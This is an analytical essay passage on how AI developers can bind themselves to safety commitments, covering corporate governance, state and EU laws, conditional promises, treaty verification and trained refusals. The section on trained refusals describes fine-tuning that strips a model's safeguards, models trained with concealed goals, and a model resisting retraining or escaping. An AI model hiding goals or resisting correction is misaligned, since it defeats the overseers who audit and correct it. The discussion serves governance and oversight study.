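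Directors can defend almost any decision as a balance of competing interests. Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought Anthropic had wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and Delaware judges defer to directors who informed themselves and had no personal stake in the decision.

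The public benefit corporation is more useful to directors who already want to be careful. The law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter, which was so high that the directors would have had a duty to accept it even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect, and can remove, four of the company's seven directors. The trust has places for five trustees, whom Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as insulated from any financial interest in the company. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose their own successors. Anthropic must also notify them before certain major steps, which include handing a sufficiently capable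 model to someone else, according to the blogger loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the listing documents give the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gave them a direct say over releases in one case. Both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that rivals' models already pose. But the board only has to consult the trust before rewriting that policy.

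The trust's majority can also shrink without any change to the rules. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and loops found that the trustees had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking ties.

Critics have worried more that shareholders could override the trust outright. The trust serves a purpose instead of named beneficiaries, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that the company and large shareholders can enforce the trust's terms, and that a large enough majority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. When Anthropic filed for its listing in June 2026, a supermajority of investors could still end the trust,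 according to Fortune (2026).

### What a stock-market listing changes

Just before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it issued a single special share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, however many ordinary shares Anthropic sells, which is enough to elect the directors for the three seats that the trust does not control. Any four of the founders can direct the share's vote, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). If they can't form a majority, the share follows the public's vote, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

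Employees other than the founders get a class of shares that votes only on limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the plan would give them tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, the trust restrains outside investors much more than the founders. Investors who want quicker returns can't force Anthropic to cut its safety spending, but no outsider can vote the founders out if the founders' values drift.

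Anthropic's listing makes it easier for shareholders to sue. Challenging how a Delaware public benefit corporation balances its interests normally requires 2 per cent of its shares, which in Anthropic's case was worth about $30 billion at the closing price on 20 November. For a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough. Judges would still defer to the directors, but many more people can now make the directors explain themselves in court.

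Anthropic also has commitments that work against caution because they reward growth. Zinner reports about $900 billion in contracts, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. That comes to $194 million a day, or $2.7 billion for a pause as long as OpenAI's in August. A pause in training would not waste all of this money, because the chips could still serve customers. The $117 billion that Anthropic expects to keep from the share sale also gives it more time to be cautious. But Anthropic cannot cancel these contracts simply by announcing a change of policy.

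### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 needed the acquiescence of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. They agreed not to oppose it in return for several undertakings:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, and not the shareholders' returns.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit parent, can halt a release even if the company's own rules would allow it.
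- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
- The attorneys general receive advance notice of significant changes to how OpenAI is governed.

This arrangement is stronger on paper than Anthropic's, because the Foundation appoints all the company's directors and one of its committees can stop a particular model. But the two boards began with almost the same members. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Delaware required at least two such directors within a year. Someone who has approved a launch as a company director is unlikely to judge it differently as a Foundation director.

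OpenAI cannot quietly drop these undertakings, since two attorneys general hold copies and can go to court, but it can ask for new terms. An expert interviewed by Fortune would not be surprised to see it do so if its structure lowered what investors would pay for its shares. The attorneys general would then have to decide whether to risk a dispute with one of California's most valuable companies. Both are elected, so their values and incentives can change too.

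### Laws that hold companies to their own promises

Eleven companies followed Anthropic in publishing safety frameworks, and Williams and Freund observe that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then built on those frameworks. Such laws can make a company's voluntary promises legally binding.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The developer may not make materially false statements about its compliance. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and it may not retaliate against employees who report catastrophic dangers. Without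 reports from employees, state officials have no easy way to learn that a company skipped a test.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. The payments-industry site The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration for large developers.

The fines are small compared with Anthropic's revenue. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first offence in New York. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force the company to hand over documents, which would probably deter it more than the fine.

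A larger gap is that the developer writes the rule it has to obey. SB 53 requires the framework to cover certain subjects, such as how the company sets capability thresholds, but it does not require any particular level of safety. A company can weaken its framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change, and then has to follow only the new version. A vague framework is also less risky for the company than a precise one, because it is harder to violate.

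Williams and Freund add that Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework. Its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy can therefore include commitments that the law will not enforce. This lets a company set ambitious goals without fear of prosecution, but readers of such a policy may assume that the state enforces it.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 adds outside inspection by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor can catch a developer that falsely claims to have run a test. But if auditors check only whether a developer followed its own framework, they won't flag a framework that promises too little. Developers also normally pay their own auditors, an arrangement that in financial accounting has sometimes made auditors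 reluctant to upset clients.

The European Union comes closest to setting a standard that companies cannot rewrite. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, regardless of their own policies. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Most leading American developers signed at least its safety chapter in 2025, but Meta refused. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. But it still has to decide which risks are acceptable, and its political leaders also want Europe to catch up in AI.

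All these laws can change. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a federal law that would override them. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and New York was still preparing to enforce its Act eleven months later. But Congress could override every state AI law at once. A federal law with the same duties would be simpler for everyone, but one that removed the state duties without replacing them would leave American developers bound mainly by their own policies and European rules.

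Technical progress can weaken a law even if legislators don't change it. If a developer learns to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the model may fall below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Legislators would have to notice this and lower the threshold to cover the model.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer may refuse to bind itself alone and still be willing to bind itself together with its rivals. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy contained three promises of this kind, with different triggers:

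- If Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a model that could dramatically speed up research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety, and will delay until it can.
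- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

Neither of the first two promises would require Anthropic to delay in the situation it says it fears, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. The second also lets the least careful competitor release Anthropic from its promise by failing to meet the standard. If four competitors each had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting it, there would be only a 41 per cent chance that all four did.

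Treaties have run into the same problem. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. Several still haven't, so it is not in force, even though most countries have joined. A promise that takes effect once most rivals have made it is easier to trigger, but it leaves those who keep it exposed to the few who don't.

Conditional promises also depend on evidence about other companies. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to tell whether a trigger applies and will have to use its best judgment. Motivated reasoning can bias that judgment, because a developer that wants to launch can always find a reason to doubt a rival's safeguards. Outside assessors working inside several companies could judge whether a trigger applies better than any of the companies could. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's listing documents, the company accepts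 such assessors but insists that any slowdown cover the whole industry.

OpenAI's 2018 charter made an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Keeping this promise would end the rivalry. But OpenAI would decide whether the other project shared its values, and a company that has spent years trying to beat a rival will rarely conclude that the rival does.

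The windfall clause deals with rivalry over money. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies commit in advance to give away a large part of any profits so extreme that only a transformative breakthrough could explain them, such as those above 1 per cent of the world's economic output. If world output were $120 trillion, that threshold would be $1.2 trillion. At a rate of 20 per cent on profits above it, a company that made $2 trillion in a year would owe $160 billion, and one that made $100 billion would owe nothing.

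Signing a promise to share profits costs a developer little today, because it pays only if it becomes more successful than almost any company in history. The promise might also make races safer. If every team shared its profits, losing would be less painful, and in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, teams with less enmity took more care. But much of the enmity between developers may come from distrust of what a rival would do with its power, and sharing profits would not remove that distrust.

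Auditing a company's profits is easier than checking whether its model is safe. But the company could keep its profits low by spending everything on expansion, or move them to an affiliate not bound by the agreement. The company would also be extremely powerful by the time the payment was due. OpenAI's old cap on investors' returns worked in a similar way, and OpenAI removed it long before most investors could have reached it.

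A developer can try to bind itself by giving away assets early. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a public benefit fund. The shares were worth roughly $75 billion at the November closing price and will gain value if Anthropic does. But Anthropic owns the fund, so how well this binds the company depends on who controls what the fund gives away.

### Treaties with and without inspectors

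The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans states from developing or stockpiling biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

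Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss cheating and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. AI developers could raise both objections, because their model weights and training methods are valuable and easy to copy.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 includes inspections, and by 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that its members had declared. They did not find everything. International investigators concluded that Syrian forces used the nerve agent sarin in 2017, four years after Syria joined. Still, Syria gave up its declared stockpile about a year after joining, and investigators exposed its later violation within months, whereas the Soviet biological programme stayed officially secret for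 almost two decades.

Inspectors can do more when the weapon is large and comes from a few factories. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, and American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk to check what left it. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile and withdrew in 2019. Nobody knows whether continued inspections would have prevented such a test, but they would have made it harder to hide.

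Advanced AI chips resemble missiles more than germs in this respect. A handful of factories make them, and training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a system of checks based on this:

1. Governments track where the advanced chips go after they leave the factory.
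2. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model it is training.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips.
4. The developer produces records of its training runs, and inspectors repeat small parts of the training to confirm that the records match the fingerprints.

Inspecting a modest sample of chips can be enough to detect a forbidden training run. If a state uses 1 per cent of its chips for the run, inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was used. But they can only sample chips they know about, so they would miss a run on hidden chips.

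Newer proposals combine several methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, including security features inside chips, separate devices that monitor them, and protection for whistleblowers. To hide a violation, a state would have to defeat every layer that covered it. The researchers caution that many of these tools do not exist yet or have not faced a determined attacker.

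The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The monitoring threshold is this low because 16 such chips, at typical efficiency, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could not quickly exceed the training limit.

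Better methods would gradually undermine a fixed limit on computing. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 27 times the legal maximum today would fall within the limit in three years. The institute would therefore restrict some research as well. That part of the treaty would depend on interviews and informers, because inspectors can count chips but can't see whether a mathematician is working on a forbidden idea.

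Whether states can verify a commitment depends as much on what it limits as on how they inspect. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, a limit that is almost impossible to verify. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether an officer read a file before approving a strike.

### Refusals trained into the model

Someone who wants to seize a government has historically needed soldiers, officials and clerks, and enough of them can stop the attempt by refusing. AI models that do this work could remove that obstacle. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 gives this as a reason for Claude to refuse its help, as a soldier or official might, when any person or group, including Anthropic, tries to take power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether they are gaining power through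 a fair process, whether elections or courts can still check them, and whether they are acting openly.

In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, ruled out using them for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists human agency among them, but makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. A model trained this way could refuse to help a customer rig an election, but it could restrain OpenAI only if OpenAI left those boundaries unchanged.

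Trained refusals have an advantage over contracts because they are part of the model wherever it is used. The Pentagon could have broken its contract with Anthropic without the company knowing, but a trained refusal doesn't depend on anyone reporting the violation. However, such refusals are legally risky after the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

Developers can undo a model's refusals by training it further. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, through a service that OpenAI sold to customers. Developers have since improved their defences against customers, but those defences don't stop a developer's own staff. Companies also routinely train versions of their models without refusals to test for dangerous abilities. An insider who wanted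 an obedient model might only need access to one of these versions.

Anthropic does not want Claude to resist retraining. Under the constitution, Claude may decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not deceive its developers, sabotage their work or try to escape, even if Anthropic is behaving very badly. This is sensible while nobody can be sure that a model's values are good, because a model that could block its own correction might protect bad values. It also means that Claude's refusal cannot bind Anthropic, which could later train it away. The constitution covers only Claude's main, generally available models, so a specialised version might not refuse in the first place.

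The commitment therefore has to be enforced by people who would notice the retraining. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how well outsiders can do this by training a model with a concealed goal and asking four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. A customer who chats with Claude has only the fourth team's access, so outside assessors would need the weights and training records of every version, including those the company does not sell.

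Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would keep logs of all critical development work once models could dramatically speed up AI research, and would use AI to search them for training that departed from the constitution. The policy also recommended that the industry stop insiders, including chief executives, from getting around the rules on use, but this was not part of Anthropic's own plan. If only the company reads the logs, the people who ordered the retraining may also control whether anyone else finds out about it.

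### When the commitment itself is a mistake

The devices that are hardest to undo would also do the most damage if they enforced a mistake.

| Device | Who can undo it | Cost of undoing it | Time needed | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own safety policy | Its executives and board | Criticism, perhaps resignations | Days | Anyone who compares the versions |
| Anthropic's trust | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | A public break with its mission | A shareholder vote | Investors and reporters |
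| OpenAI's undertakings | OpenAI, if the attorneys general agree | A renegotiation, or a lawsuit if it breaks them | Probably months | Two attorneys general |
| A state law on frameworks | State legislators, Congress or a court | A political fight | Months or years | The public |
| A treaty with inspectors | Any member that gives notice | Rivals may stop complying too | Usually months | Inspectors and other members |
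| A trained refusal | The developer's technical staff | Very little | Hours or days | Possibly nobody outside |

In 2023, many people thought a model's danger depended mainly on how much computing went into training it. A treaty that had fixed limits on that basis for fifty years would now partly restrict the wrong thing. Anthropic's founders could similarly lock in a mistaken view about values. Their special share has no expiry date, so four people could keep deciding the general shareholder vote for decades.

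Binding rules can also protect established companies from competition. If an annual safety audit cost $5 million, it would take 1 per cent of revenue from a developer just above the $500 million line, but less than 0.01 per cent from one the size of Anthropic. The revenue threshold spares the smallest companies this cost but does little for a firm that has just crossed it. Rivals might reasonably suspect the motives of a market leader that asks for more regulation, even if it sincerely wants to prevent accidents. Scaling the fee to revenue, or funding audits through a levy on the largest developers, would answer most of this objection.

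A sunset date partly addresses the worry about lock-in, because the rule lapses unless it wins support again. The sunset date in Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act helped critics of surveillance, because the agencies that wanted the power had to persuade Congress to renew it. A sunset date in a safety law would instead help developers, who would be free of the law if legislators did nothing. It would be safer for the law to trigger a compulsory review and stay in force until legislators had voted on the result.

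Another reply is to let someone other than the bound actor amend the commitment. The attorneys general who oversee OpenAI can do this, as can a legislature. The outsider must understand the evidence and must not stand to gain from the decision, and few people meet both conditions. Technical experts might know enough but hope to work for a developer later. Judges have less to gain but would depend on others to explain the technology.

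A slow-exit rule lets an actor abandon a commitment for any reason, as long as it announces the change and then waits. Of the available commitment devices, this one relies least on anyone's judgment. Several arms-control treaties work this way, and the landmine treaty also prevents a state from withdrawing while it is at war. For a developer, the waiting period would give employees, legislators and customers time to object. If the actor had changed its mind because it had learned something, the main drawback would be the delay.

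That loss could be large where models improve every few months, because a developer might lose its lead during six months' notice. The notice period could be shorter if independent assessors confirmed that new evidence justified the change, and a stricter safeguard could take effect at once. Anthropic has promised only to publish a revised policy on or before the day it takes effect. It published version 3.0, which did not include the promise to pause, on the day that version took effect.
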